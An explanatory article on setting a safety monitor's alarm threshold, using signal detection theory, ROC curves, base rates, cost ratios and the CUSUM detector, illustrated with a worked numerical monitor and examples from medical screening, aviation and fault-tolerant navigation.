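# Trading missed warnings against false alarms when setting a safety monitor's threshold

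## What changes when an alarm threshold is lowered?

A safety monitor is a device or program that detects signs of danger and raises an alarm when they are strong enough. Examples include smoke detectors, bedside heart monitors, collision-warning radars in cars and the classifiers that screen conversations with AI systems. Most monitors reduce their evidence to a single number, the score, which is higher when danger looks more likely. They raise an alarm if the score is at or above a fixed value, the threshold. The unsafe state is the condition the monitor is meant to catch, which may be present already (a fire) or about to occur (a crash).

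Choosing a threshold is difficult because the scores of safe and unsafe states usually overlap. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with glaucoma, an eye disease that usually goes with high pressure inside the eye. In the paper's simplified figures, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. Any threshold inside that range will miss some diseased eyes and flag some healthy ones.

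Each check ends in one of four ways. When the state is unsafe, an alarm is a hit and silence is a miss. When the state is safe, an alarm is a false alarm and silence is correct. Two rates summarise these outcomes. The true-positive rate is the share of unsafe states that raise an alarm; the rest are misses. The false-alarm rate, also called the false-positive rate, is the share of safe states that raise an alarm; the rest are correct silences.

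Calculating this false-alarm rate requires countable safe cases, such as parcels passing through a scanner. In *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, an article for managers of US military and homeland-security programmes, Cazares (2017) notes that many detection systems have no natural unit to count. Their engineers often report false alarms per hour or per unit of area instead.

Lowering the threshold keeps every existing alarm and adds new ones for cases whose scores fall between the new threshold and the old one. Because the scores of safe and unsafe cases overlap, the new alarms include some of each, so the true-positive rate and the false-alarm rate rise together. Raising the threshold lowers both. Swets and colleagues call a low threshold lenient and a high one strict. The word "conservative" is ambiguous, because signal detection researchers use it for a high threshold, which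 limits false alarms, while a safety engineer may well use it for a low one, which limits misses.

### A worked monitor

Suppose a monitor makes 10,000 checks and the state is unsafe in 10 of them. The base rate, or the share of all cases that are unsafe, is then 0.1%. Suppose also that the scores from safe checks form a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the scores from unsafe checks form a bell curve with an average of 2 and the same standard deviation. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is called d′ ("d-prime"). It is a common measure of how well a detector separates safe from unsafe cases, and here it equals 2.

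With the threshold at 2, half of the unsafe curve lies above it, so the monitor catches 5 of the 10 unsafe states. About 2.3% of the safe curve also lies above it, which produces about 227 false alarms in 9,990 safe checks. When the threshold is lowered to 1, about 84% of the unsafe curve lies above it, so the monitor catches 8.4 unsafe states on average. About 16% of the safe curve is now above it too, and false alarms rise to about 1,585. The lower threshold catches 3.4 more unsafe states but adds 1,358 false alarms, or about 398 for each extra catch.

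The person who answers the alarms will notice the positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are real. Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 reduces it from about 2.2% (5 out of 232 alarms) to about 0.5%. The table gives the same quantities over a wider range.

| Threshold | True-positive rate | False-alarm rate | Unsafe states caught (of 10) | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
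|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.003% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 42% |
| 3 | 16% | 0.13% | 1.6 | 13 | 11% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 5.0 | 227 | 2.2% |
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 8.4 | 1,585 | 0.5% |
| 0 | 98% | 50% | 9.8 | 4,995 | 0.2% |

The lower the threshold goes, the more false alarms it adds for each extra unsafe check caught. Lowering it from 3 to 2 adds about 63 false alarms per extra catch, going from 2 to 1 adds 398, and going from 1 to 0 adds roughly 2,500. This happens because the bell curve for unsafe checks gets lower relative to the one for safe checks as the score falls. At a score of 2, the unsafe curve is about 7.4 times as high as the safe one, so that score is much more typical of danger than of safety. At a score of 1 the curves cross, and the score is no evidence either way. An alarm at a score of exactly 1 is real about once in a thousand times, which is the base rate. Below that point,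 the monitor adds alarms on checks that are less likely than average to be unsafe.

This also means that the positive predictive value overstates how often borderline alarms are real. At a threshold of 2, real alarms make up 2.2% of the total, but that average includes the high scores. Among alarms that score just at the threshold, about 1 in 136 is real, or 0.7%. An operator considering a small change to the threshold should look at these borderline alarms, since they are the only ones it would affect.

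If the monitor in the worked example makes one check a minute, 10,000 checks take about a week, and lowering the threshold raises false alarms from 33 a day to 228. Whether three or four more catches a week justify the extra false alarms depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, which the calculation so far does not take into account.

### The ROC curve

A monitor's operating point is the pair of true-positive and false-alarm rates it has at a given threshold. The ROC curve plots these pairs for every possible threshold, with the true-positive rate on the vertical axis and the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis. ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic", a name from the Second World War, when radar engineers had to tell aircraft from noise in a receiver's signal. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox set out the mathematical theory in 1954, and psychologists, including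 Swets, soon used it to separate how well a person perceives a faint signal from how readily they report one. It later spread to medicine and many other fields.

Anyone with scored cases whose true state is known can draw the curve. Swets and colleagues describe the procedure for a score that is an estimated probability. The investigator sets a threshold at 0.90, calculates the two rates, plots the point, and repeats this at 0.80, 0.70 and so on. The table for the worked monitor already contains five points. At a threshold of 4, the monitor hardly ever raises an alarm, so the point is almost in the bottom left corner. As the threshold falls, the curve climbs steeply through the point where the monitor flags 0.13% of safe cases and 16% of unsafe ones, then through 2.3% and 50%. It bends at 16% and 84% and flattens towards the top right corner, where every check raises an alarm. A score unrelated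 to danger would give a straight diagonal between the two corners, because any threshold would flag the same share of safe and unsafe cases.

The slope of the curve at any point equals the ratio of the heights of the two score distributions at the threshold that produces that point. For the example monitor, the slope is about 7.4 at a threshold of 2 and exactly 1 at a threshold of 1. Swets and colleagues use this slope to measure where a decision-maker has set the threshold, because it does not depend on the units of the score. They report that thresholds in practice range from a slope of about 5 at the strict end to about one fifth at the lenient end.

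### Moving along a curve and moving to a better one

Changing the threshold moves the monitor's operating point along its existing curve. Moving to a higher curve, which means catching more unsafe cases at the same false-alarm rate, requires a detector whose evidence separates safe from unsafe cases more cleanly. The two changes are easy to confuse because both can raise the true-positive rate.

Swets and colleagues give an example from breast-cancer screening. A radiologist who acts whenever the estimated probability of cancer is at least 5% might detect 80% of cancers and wrongly flag 20% of healthy women. With the threshold at 2%, the figures might be 95% and 50%. Lowering the threshold finds 15 more of every 100 cancers and wrongly flags 30 more of every 100 healthy women. It is hard to tell from these rates alone whether the second radiologist reads the images better or merely requires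 less evidence. Under the bell-curve model, the first pair of rates implies a d′ of about 1.68 and the second a d′ of about 1.64, so the two points lie on practically the same curve, and the extra detections come entirely from the lower threshold.

The 15 additional cancers found are per 100 women with cancer, and the 30 additional false alarms are per 100 women without it, so the figures don't mean two false alarms for each additional cancer found. If 1% of the women screened had cancer, there would be 198 additional false alarms for each additional cancer found.

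For comparison, Swets's research group improved detection itself. Six general radiologists from community hospitals read 118 mammograms as usual, then read them again months later with a checklist of features and a computer's estimate of the probability of cancer. Their true-positive rate rose at every false-alarm rate. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, it rose from 67% to 80%. They could instead have kept the true-positive rate at 67% and cut the false-alarm rate from 20% to 8%. In a referral hospital where 32% of 1,000 cases are malignant, the hospital would use these aids to find 42 more cancers or spare 82 patients a false alarm, or it could choose any mixture of the two by adjusting the threshold.

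The benefit of a better curve depends on the monitor's threshold. Swets and colleagues add that a less invasive form of biopsy had since made false alarms in mammography less harmful, so radiologists may have moved to lower thresholds. The aided and unaided curves are closer together at those thresholds, so the gain is smaller.

In the worked example, a better detector might raise the average unsafe score from 2 to 3. With the threshold still at 2, it would catch 8.4 unsafe states and raise the same 227 false alarms. The original detector would raise 1,585 false alarms to catch as many unsafe states.

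### Why the area under the curve does not set the threshold

Researchers often summarize a ROC curve by the area under it, as a share of the whole square. An area of 0.5 means that the detector does no better than chance, and an area of 1 means that it separates safe and unsafe cases perfectly. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. In the mammography trial, the area rose from 0.81 to 0.87. For the monitor in the worked example, it is 0.92.

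The area of 0.92 measures how good the detector is across all thresholds, including every one in the table above, from the threshold that raises hardly any alarms to the one that flags half of all safe checks. It therefore cannot show which threshold to choose. Any sensible choice must take into account the base rate and how serious each kind of error is, and the area leaves out both.

The area under the curve can even mislead someone choosing between detectors, because it includes parts of the curve that nobody would use, such as the right-hand half, where more than half of safe cases raise an alarm. Suppose a second monitor has the same safe scores as the original, but its unsafe scores average about 3.16 and vary twice as widely. Its area is also 0.92. At a threshold of 2, both monitors raise 227 false alarms, but the second catches 7.2 of the 10 unsafe states while the original catches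 5. At a threshold of 0, the original catches slightly more. An operator who can tolerate only a few hundred false alarms should therefore prefer the second monitor, even though the areas are the same.

The result in the same example depends heavily on the assumption of two equally wide bell curves. According to Swets and colleagues, real ROC curves usually differ only slightly from the ideal shape. But for a monitor of rare events, only the far left of the curve matters, and that part depends on the few safe cases with unusually high scores. A small error in the assumed shape can make the number of false alarms there several times higher or lower.

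### Why most alarms are false when danger is rare

The worked monitor's detector is reasonably good, but 98% of its alarms are false at a threshold of 2, mainly because unsafe states are so rare. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) made this argument in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* about devices that warn a driver of an impending crash. By then engineers had cheap and reliable radars, sensors with little noise, and accurate algorithms for particular kinds of crash, such as rear-end collisions. But even a system with a high detection rate and a low false-alarm rate could give the driver mostly false alarms, because collisions are a tiny fraction of all the situations the system monitors. The argument is mathematical and needs no road data, and it applies to any monitor of rare events, whatever its sensors.

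The calculation is short. Write b for the base rate, T for the true-positive rate and F for the false-alarm rate. Then:

positive predictive value = (b × T) / (b × T + (1 − b) × F)

The numerator is the share of all cases that are real alarms, and the denominator is the share that are alarms, real or false. When b is very small, 1 − b is nearly 1, so even a small F can outweigh b × T. For example, suppose a hypothetical collision detector catches 99.9% of true emergencies and wrongly responds to only 0.1% of harmless situations. If one situation in 100,000 is a true emergency, about 1% of the detector's alarms are real.

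The odds that an alarm is real equal the odds of danger before the alarm multiplied by T / F. In the worked monitor, T / F is about 22 at a threshold of 2, so an alarm is strong evidence of danger. But the odds of danger before the alarm were only 1 to 999, so the alarm raises them to only about 1 to 45. Lowering the threshold to 1 reduces T / F to 5.3.

With the same detector and the same threshold of 2, only the base rate need change to produce a completely different impression:

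| Unsafe checks | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 96% |
| 1 in 10 | 71% |
| 1 in 100 | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.2% |

The top row matters because developers often test a detector on roughly equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples. Such a test can measure the true-positive rate and the false-alarm rate accurately, but its positive predictive value will be far too high for a setting where danger is rare.

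Cazares describes the resulting disagreement between the people who build detectors and the people who use them. In an invented example, a cargo scanner examines 10,100 items, of which 100 contain explosives. It catches 90 of these and raises false alarms on 500 of the 10,000 harmless items. The developer is satisfied with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The operator opens 590 items and finds explosives in 90, so only 15% of the alarms are real. Both figures are correct. The operator's figure matters because it may affect how people respond to the next alarm.

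In this example, by contrast, the absence of an alarm is very reliable, since 9,500 of the 9,510 items that raise no alarm are harmless. But when harmful items are rare, this is true of almost any detector. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be right in 9,990 of the worked monitor's 10,000 checks, while the worked monitor at a threshold of 2 is right in only about 9,768. Overall accuracy would therefore favour a device that misses every unsafe state.

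Raising the threshold increases the share of alarms that are real, but at a base rate this low, it also means missing many more unsafe states. For half of its alarms to be real, the monitor in the worked example would need a threshold of about 4.2, and it would then miss more than 98% of unsafe states. A better detector helps more, but most alarms are still false. With a d′ of 3 and a threshold of 2, the monitor catches 84% of unsafe states, but only 3.6% of its alarms are real.

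## When is it worth accepting more false alarms?

In the worked example, lowering the monitor's threshold from 2 to 1 adds about 398 false alarms for each extra catch. The lower threshold is better if one miss is worse than that many false alarms. The cost ratio is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. An operator can calculate the best threshold from this ratio, the base rate and the ROC curve.

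### The expected-cost rule

As before, let b be the base rate, T the true-positive rate and F the false-alarm rate. Let M be the net loss from a miss, which is how much worse silence is than an alarm when the state is unsafe. Let A be the net loss from a false alarm, which is how much worse an alarm is than silence when the state is safe. Both are differences because correct responses have downsides too. An alarm during a real fire still empties the building, so the net loss from missing a fire is the harm an alarm would have prevented, minus the disruption of the evacuation.

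The average cost of errors per check is then:

cost = b × (1 − T) × M + (1 − b) × F × A

Suppose the operator lowers the threshold a little, so that T rises by ΔT and F rises by ΔF. The extra catches save b × ΔT × M, and the extra false alarms cost (1 − b) × ΔF × A. The saving is larger as long as:

ΔT / ΔF > [(1 − b) / b] × (A / M)

The left side is the slope of the ROC curve, which falls as the threshold does. The operator should keep lowering the threshold until the slope has dropped to the value on the right:

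best slope = (safe share ÷ unsafe share) × (net cost of a false alarm ÷ net cost of a miss)

The last fraction, A / M, is 1 divided by the cost ratio.

Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) derived this result in *The theory of signal detectability* while working out how an observer should decide whether a varying voltage contains a signal or only noise. Swets and colleagues state it with four terms instead of two, adding the benefit of a correct warning to the cost of a miss, and the benefit of correctly staying silent to the cost of a false alarm. In their example, a forecaster cares twice as much about being right when severe weather is coming as when it is not. If severe weather has a 50% chance of occurring, the best slope is 1/2, which means a fairly low threshold.

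An appendix on medical screening, the National Academies' *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening*, shows how much the base rate matters. In its example, early detection of a slow-growing cancer gains a patient half a year of life, 10 times the 0.05 years that a false alarm takes away through the risks of surgery. If 10% of the people screened have the disease, the best slope is 0.90, and the test catches 80% of cases with a false-alarm rate of 17%. If only 1% have it, the best slope is 9.9, and the test should catch just 42% of cases, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The harm to each patient is the same, but a low threshold in the second population would send too many healthy people to surgery.

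### The rule as a probability

The rule is simpler when the score is an estimated probability of danger. The odds of danger at a given score equal the odds before the check multiplied by the ROC slope at that score. At the best threshold, these odds are 1 to the cost ratio. The monitor should therefore raise an alarm whenever:

probability of danger ≥ 1 / (1 + cost ratio)

If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the break-even probability is 1 in 101, or just under 1%. The base rate needs no separate adjustment because the probability already includes it. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) prove an equivalent result in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation Practices*. They express the loss from responding to any alarm, real or false, as a fraction of the loss from a miss, and that fraction is the best threshold.

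Their proof requires a calibrated score, meaning that about 5% of cases scored 5% are unsafe, and likewise for every other score. *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2018) compares two classifiers, with areas under the ROC curve of 0.79 and 0.67, by their average loss over a wide range of weights for misses and false alarms. With thresholds at the break-even probability, the classifier with the larger area did worse, losing 0.328 against 0.231, a sign that its probabilities were poorly calibrated. It did better, losing 0.188 against 0.248, when cases were flagged by rank alone, with the share flagged depending on the weights. An operator with an uncalibrated score should therefore choose the threshold using the slope of a measured ROC curve rather than rely on the probabilities.

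### The worked monitor at different cost ratios

For the worked monitor, the slope at a threshold t is e^(2t − 2), and the safe share is 999 times the unsafe share. Setting the slope equal to 999 divided by the cost ratio gives the best threshold:

t = 1 + ½ ln(999 / cost ratio)

| Cost ratio | Alarm if probability is at least | Best threshold | Unsafe states caught (of 10) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
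| 1 | 50% | 4.45 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 9% | 3.30 | 1.0 | 5 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.15 | 4.4 | 157 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 1.00 | 8.4 | 1,585 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | −0.15 | 9.8 | 5,598 |

The best threshold falls by about 1.15 for each tenfold increase in how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. A threshold of 1 is best only if a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm. An operator who considers a miss 100 times as bad should accept missing more than half of all unsafe states, because catching more would add enough false alarms to outweigh the benefit.

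The choice of threshold matters more when the detector is good. In *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, Scurich, John and Burns (2022) considered a case where both states are equally common and both errors equally bad. At its best threshold, a detector with a d′ of 1 has an error rate of 31%, and one with a d′ of 2 has an error rate of 16%. Both rates approach 50% as the threshold moves away from its best value in either direction, so the better detector's error rate can rise further. They also collected published d′ values for tests such as polygraphs, tornado forecasts and prostate screening. Most lie between 1 and 2, which puts the monitor in the worked example at the good end of the range.

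### Mammograms, HIV tests and aircraft wings

Swets and colleagues say that choosing between the two breast-cancer thresholds described earlier, the higher catching 80% of cancers and the lower 95%, requires weighing benefits and drawbacks. We can use their base rates to calculate how much worse a missed cancer must be than a false alarm to justify the lower threshold. In broad screening, where about 3% of women have cancer, the lower threshold adds about 65 false alarms for each additional cancer found. In a referral hospital, where about 33% do, it adds about 4. Someone who considers a missed cancer 20 times as bad as a false alarm should therefore choose the higher threshold for screening and the lower one for the hospital.

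Nobody made this adjustment for HIV blood tests. Swets and colleagues compared three widely used tests and found thresholds at slopes of 0.40, 1.20 and 1.15, with no published reason for any of them. One test caught 95% of infections and wrongly flagged 17% of uninfected samples. Another, with the same area under its curve, caught 92% and wrongly flagged 5%. Manufacturers had chosen the thresholds for screening donated blood, where a false alarm wastes a pint of blood, and kept them when clinics began using the tests to diagnose people.

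The thresholds also stayed the same across groups with very different infection rates, from about 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If a missed infection and a false alarm are equally bad, the best slope is over 3,000 for the donors and close to 1 for the clinic visitors. The harm from each kind of error can also change. *Better Decisions through Science* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000), a popular version of the argument, notes that better confirmatory tests had since made false diagnoses rare and that new drugs had made early diagnosis more valuable. Both changes favour testing more people, and the article recommends screening almost every adult.

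Cracks in aircraft wings are so rare that a low threshold for reporting them would ground an unworkable number of sound aircraft, even though a miss endangers a planeload of passengers and a false alarm only grounds a plane. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and had more than 250 technicians inspect them with ultrasound or eddy currents. The technicians' false-alarm rates ranged from zero to almost 100%. In effect, each technician was weighing misses against false alarms in their own way. Swets and colleagues found no sign that the industry had responded by setting a common threshold.

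### Rules that leave the cost ratio unstated

Many operators never write down a cost ratio and instead fix one of the error rates or maximise an index. Each of these rules still implies a cost ratio, which is worth calculating because the operator may not agree with it.

One common rule, the Neyman–Pearson approach, is to cap the false-alarm rate and catch as many unsafe states as possible within the cap. Neyman and Pearson proved that the best test for this raises an alarm when the evidence is sufficiently more likely under danger than under safety. With a single score like the worked monitor's, the operator lowers the threshold until the false-alarm rate reaches the cap. A cap of 10% gives a threshold of 1.28, catches 76% of unsafe states and implies a cost ratio of about 570. A cap of 1% gives a threshold of 2.33, catches 37% and implies a cost ratio of about 70. Swets and colleagues consider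 a cap reasonable when a certain false-alarm rate is acceptable and anything above it is intolerable. The rule's weakness is that it ignores the base rate. If unsafe states became ten times as common, the threshold would stay the same, even though alarms would be far more likely to be real.

The opposite rule sets a minimum true-positive rate. Scurich and colleagues studied a system that picks out low-risk airline passengers for quicker screening. A miss puts a riskier passenger in the quick lane, and a false alarm sends a low-risk passenger through standard screening. With a d′ of 2, keeping 90% of the riskier passengers out of the quick lane also keeps out 23% of the low-risk ones. Raising the minimum to 99% increases that 23% to 62%. With a d′ of 1, the corresponding figures are about 60% and 90%. For the monitor in the worked example, a 99% minimum would produce about 6,270 false alarms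 and imply a cost ratio of about 14,000.

US airport security uses no fixed threshold to decide who gets quick screening. Passengers with better scores are more likely to get it, but nobody is certain to, so an attacker cannot rely on it. Scurich and colleagues estimate that, at a d′ of 2, a moderate amount of randomness nearly doubles the expected cost of errors, from 0.16 to 0.30. The randomness can still be worthwhile if it deters enough attacks. The expected-cost rule leaves out this benefit because it takes the base rate as fixed.

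Medical researchers often choose the threshold that maximises Youden's index, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-alarm rate. Youden wrote in 1950 that the index treats both errors as equally undesirable. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, shows that this is true only when half of all cases are positive. The index is highest where the ROC slope is 1, so the cost ratio it implies between a miss and a false alarm is the share of safe cases divided by the share of unsafe ones. If 25% of patients have a disease, one missed patient counts as much as three false alarms. If 75% have it, one false alarm counts as much as three missed patients. Smits notes that an oncologist would hardly value a missed lung cancer differently in men and women just because the disease is more common in men. For the worked monitor, the index gives a threshold of 1 and a cost ratio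 of 999, whatever the monitor is used for.

Maximising overall accuracy treats a miss as exactly as bad as a false alarm, so when danger is rare, it favours a monitor that hardly ever raises an alarm. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024, and accuracy was still the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of the three.

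Net benefit, a measure from clinical research, makes the cost ratio explicit. It divides the number of false alarms by the cost ratio and subtracts the result from the number of real alarms, which gives a value in catches. *Decision curve analysis revisited* shows that net benefit is highest at the threshold where the ROC slope satisfies the expected-cost rule. Net benefit also shows whether the monitor is worth having. At a cost ratio of 100, the worked monitor has a net benefit of 2.8 catches at its best threshold, 2.15. At a threshold of 1, its net benefit is −7.4, which is worse than having no monitor.

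### Limits on precision and review capacity

The expected-cost rule assigns the same cost to every false alarm. But operators have a limited number of people to check alarms, and those people may stop trusting a monitor whose alarms are usually false. *Partial VOROS* (Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues, 2026) adds these two limits to the ROC curve. A minimum precision (positive predictive value) becomes a straight line rising from the bottom left corner, and only points above it are allowed. A maximum number of alarms becomes a line sloping steeply downwards, and only points below it are allowed. The operator then picks the point with the lowest expected cost on the part of the curve that meets both limits.

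When danger is rare, the precision limit can force a monitor to miss most unsafe states. Ratigan and colleagues cite a survey of critical-care doctors in South Korea, whose median answer was that at least 28.5% of a warning system's alarms should be real. To meet that standard, the monitor in the worked example would need a threshold of about 3.7, and it would catch fewer than one in 20 unsafe states. At a base rate of 4.6%, as in one of Ratigan and colleagues' hospital datasets, the same monitor could meet the standard with a threshold of about 1.3 and catch three-quarters of unsafe states.

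Limited staff can force a higher threshold than the relative harm of misses and false alarms would justify. Suppose the staff can check only 100 alarms per 10,000 checks. The lowest threshold they can use is then about 2.34, which catches 3.7 of the 10 unsafe states. From there, catching one more would add about 68 false alarms. If the operator considers a miss worse than 68 false alarms, adding reviewers may help more than adjusting the threshold further.

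These limits can also change which detector is best. Ratigan and colleagues reanalysed the ROC curves of three patient warning scores (NEWS, its successor NEWS2 and the Rothman Index) from about 363,000 patient stays in seven Connecticut hospitals. An earlier analysis had concluded that NEWS was the best of the three. Under their method, NEWS was best when staff could respond to alarms on more than 5% of cases. When staff could respond to fewer, NEWS2 was best if the required precision was high, and the Rothman Index was best if it was lower.

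A monitor that meets a limit on false alarms on past data may not meet it later. In one test on intensive-care records, Ratigan and colleagues required that at least half of all alarms be real. Several models met this requirement on the data used to choose them but not on new patients, and in one case only 44% of alarms were real. The researchers suggest aiming for a slightly stricter limit than necessary.

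### When an alarm switches to a backup

Some monitors hand control to a backup system instead of alerting a person. *On Threshold Optimization in Fault Tolerant Systems* (Gustafsson, Åslund and colleagues, 2008) works out the best threshold for this case. Its example is the Swedish Gripen fighter aircraft, where a monitor compares the main navigation system with an independent backup. The combined system fails if the main system breaks down and the monitor misses it, or if the monitor raises an alarm, rightly or wrongly, and the backup then breaks down.

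Let p₁ be the probability that the main system fails and p₂ the probability that the backup fails. The probability that the combined system fails is:

(1 − p₁) × p₂ × F − p₁ × (1 − p₂) × T + p₁

This is lowest where the ROC slope equals what Gustafsson and colleagues call the influence ratio:

influence ratio = [(1 − p₁) × p₂] / [p₁ × (1 − p₂)]

When both probabilities are small, the influence ratio is close to p₂ / p₁. This is the expected-cost rule with a base rate of p₁ and a cost ratio of (1 − p₂) / p₂. A false alarm matters only because the backup might fail, so a more reliable backup justifies a lower threshold. For the monitor in the worked example, the best threshold would be about 2.16 if its alarms activated a backup that failed once in 100 uses, and about −0.15 if the backup failed once in 10,000 uses.

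In another of their examples, the monitored sensor fails 20% of the time and the influence ratio is 4.1. Their figures imply that the whole system would fail about 4 times in 10,000 if it never switched, about 10 times if it always switched, and about 3 times with the best threshold. In other designs, the monitor is useless. If the backup is less reliable than what remains of the main system after a fault, the system should never switch, even when the alarm is correct. If the backup is more reliable than even a healthy main system, the system should always use the backup.

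The formula counts only complete failures, so a needless switch doesn't count against the monitor if the backup survives. When switching interrupts a mission or stops useful work, the net harm of a false alarm is greater, so the best threshold is higher.

### What if nobody can say how bad a catastrophe is?

Swets and colleagues argue that any threshold implies a judgment about how many false alarms are worth accepting to prevent one plane crash or murder. They accept that stating this number is difficult and invites criticism, and they observe that no court has ever said how many harmless people a hospital may detain to avoid releasing one violent patient. But stating the number lets others dispute and correct it, which relying on intuition does not.

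People can weigh missed warnings against false alarms very differently without saying so. Swets and colleagues cite a 1980s survey that asked directors of AIDS testing centres how likely infection had to be before they would discuss a shorter life expectancy with a patient. A quarter would do so at a probability above 15%, and half wanted at least 95%. Starting at 15% implies that saying nothing to an infected patient is nearly 6 times as bad as alarming an uninfected one, while waiting for 95% implies that alarming the uninfected patient is 19 times as bad as saying nothing to the infected one.

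Often the operator needs only to decide whether the cost ratio is above or below a break-even value. Swets and colleagues mention a detector of plastic explosives in luggage that would catch 95% of bombs and wrongly flag 5% of harmless bags. By one estimate, it would raise 5 million false alarms for each bomb found. If clearing a false alarm costs $20, the detector pays for itself when a missed bomb would do more than $100 million of damage. A bomb that killed 200 people would exceed that if each life is valued at more than $500,000. The better objections are practical, such as whether staff could search that many bags and still search them carefully.

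When a single break-even value isn't enough to decide whether to accept more false alarms, a range of cost ratios may be. Flores and colleagues note that experts can rarely give an exact cost ratio but can often give plausible bounds, and the paper provides a way to average a classifier's losses between those bounds. For hospitals, Ratigan and colleagues draw on recent economic estimates to assume that a missed deterioration costs 20 to 40 times as much as a false alarm. That range would put the threshold for the monitor in the worked example between about 2.6 and 3.0.

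Smits goes further and argues that it is enough to know which error is worse, but this is too optimistic for rare dangers. A miss is worse than a false alarm at every cost ratio above 1, and in the table above, the false alarms at those ratios range from almost none to more than 5,000.

A moderate error in estimating the cost ratio raises the expected cost only slightly. If the true ratio is 100 and the operator of the monitor in the worked example uses 50 or 200, the expected cost is 5% to 9% above the minimum. If the operator knows only that the ratio is between 100 and 10,000, a threshold of 1 gives an expected cost about 2.4 times the minimum at either extreme. Choosing the best threshold for one extreme when the other is true would give an expected cost nearly 8 times the minimum.

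A range of estimates for how much worse a missed warning is than a false alarm doesn't help someone who insists that a catastrophe is infinitely bad. The rule would then require an alarm at every check, and the only way to obey it would be to shut the system down. Anyone who lets the system run is treating a missed warning as only finitely worse than a false alarm.

The best threshold depends on the odds of danger multiplied by how many times worse a missed warning is than a false alarm. For rare dangers, underestimating the base rate tenfold therefore shifts the threshold as much as underestimating that ratio tenfold. The base rate may be the harder of the two to estimate, because a tenfold error would be easy to make for a catastrophe that has never happened.

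## How much earlier does a lower threshold give warning?

Lowering the threshold usually lengthens the lead time, which is the time between an alarm and the last moment when action can still help. Signs of danger usually grow as the danger approaches, so they reach a lower threshold sooner.

Evidence of a coming failure is weakest early on, when action would help most. Suppose a machine overheats over six minutes and then fails. Its average score rises steadily from 0, the value for a healthy machine, to 3 at the moment of failure, with a standard deviation of 1 throughout. A safe shutdown takes three minutes, so it must start by the time the average score reaches 1.5. A check with a threshold of 2 would catch 84% of failures at the moment of failure, but only 31% three minutes earlier. To catch 84% at that earlier point, the operator would need a threshold of 0.5, which raises the false-alarm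 rate from 2.3% to 31%.

An operator should measure the true-positive rate at the last moment that leaves enough time to respond, and count any later alarm as a miss. Testing on machines that are already failing would make this detector look much better than it is.

### False alarms accumulate over repeated checks

A monitor that watches for developing danger has to check repeatedly, and each check can raise a false alarm. If the false-alarm rate is 1% per check and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 checks is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Successive checks often share much of their evidence, which makes false alarms cluster and lowers the chance of having any. On average, one check in 100 still raises a false alarm.

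A false-alarm rate therefore means little without its unit. Operators should state it per hour or per episode, where an episode is one complete run, such as a flight or a conversation. To keep the chance of any false alarm to 5% over an episode of 100 independent checks, the monitor in the worked example would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% per check. Its threshold would then be 3.28, and each check would catch only 10% of unsafe states, compared with 37% at a false-alarm rate of 1% per check.

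Repeated checks also give the monitor more chances to catch a danger that persists. If the state becomes unsafe and stays that way, the threshold determines how long the monitor takes to notice:

| Threshold | Average checks between false alarms | Average checks to detect a lasting danger |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 741 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 44 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 1.2 |

Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 gives warning about four checks earlier but makes false alarms 17 times as frequent. Lowering it again to 1 gives warning less than one check earlier than a threshold of 2 does, and makes false alarms seven times as frequent as they are at 2.

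### Adding up the evidence: the CUSUM detector

The monitor in the table forgets each check before making the next, so it ignores a run of scores that are all slightly too high. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) detector, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for factory inspection, keeps a running total instead. It works in three steps:

1. It converts each observation into evidence, the natural logarithm of how much more likely that observation is under danger than under safety. If danger raises the average observation from 0 to 1 and the standard deviation is 1, an observation of x adds x − 0.5.
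2. It adds this evidence to the running total and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. Without the reset, a long safe period would build up a large negative total, and a new danger would have to cancel it first.
3. It raises an alarm when the total reaches the threshold.

For example, the observations 0.2, −0.4, 1.3, 0.9 and 1.6 produce totals of 0, 0, 0.8, 1.2 and 2.3. The last three observations together start to suggest danger, although none of the five is unusual alone.

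With a threshold of h, the average time between false alarms is at least eʰ observations. An operator who will accept one false alarm per 1,000 observations can therefore set h to ln(1,000), or 6.9. Once danger begins, the total rises on average by a fixed amount per observation, called the information per observation. For bell curves of equal width, this is half the square of d′. The delay is roughly the threshold divided by this rate of rise:

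delay ≈ ln(average time between false alarms) ÷ information per observation

For a shift of one standard deviation, each observation provides 0.5 units of information. Allowing a false alarm every 1,000 observations gives a delay of about 14 observations, and allowing one every 100 shortens it to about 9. Both delays are about three observations shorter when calculated more exactly, but the difference between them is almost the same.

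Each further tenfold increase in false alarms would save the same 4.6 observations. That number is larger when the signs of danger are fainter. A tenfold increase saves only about one observation for a shift of two standard deviations, as in the worked example, but about 18 for a shift of half a standard deviation.

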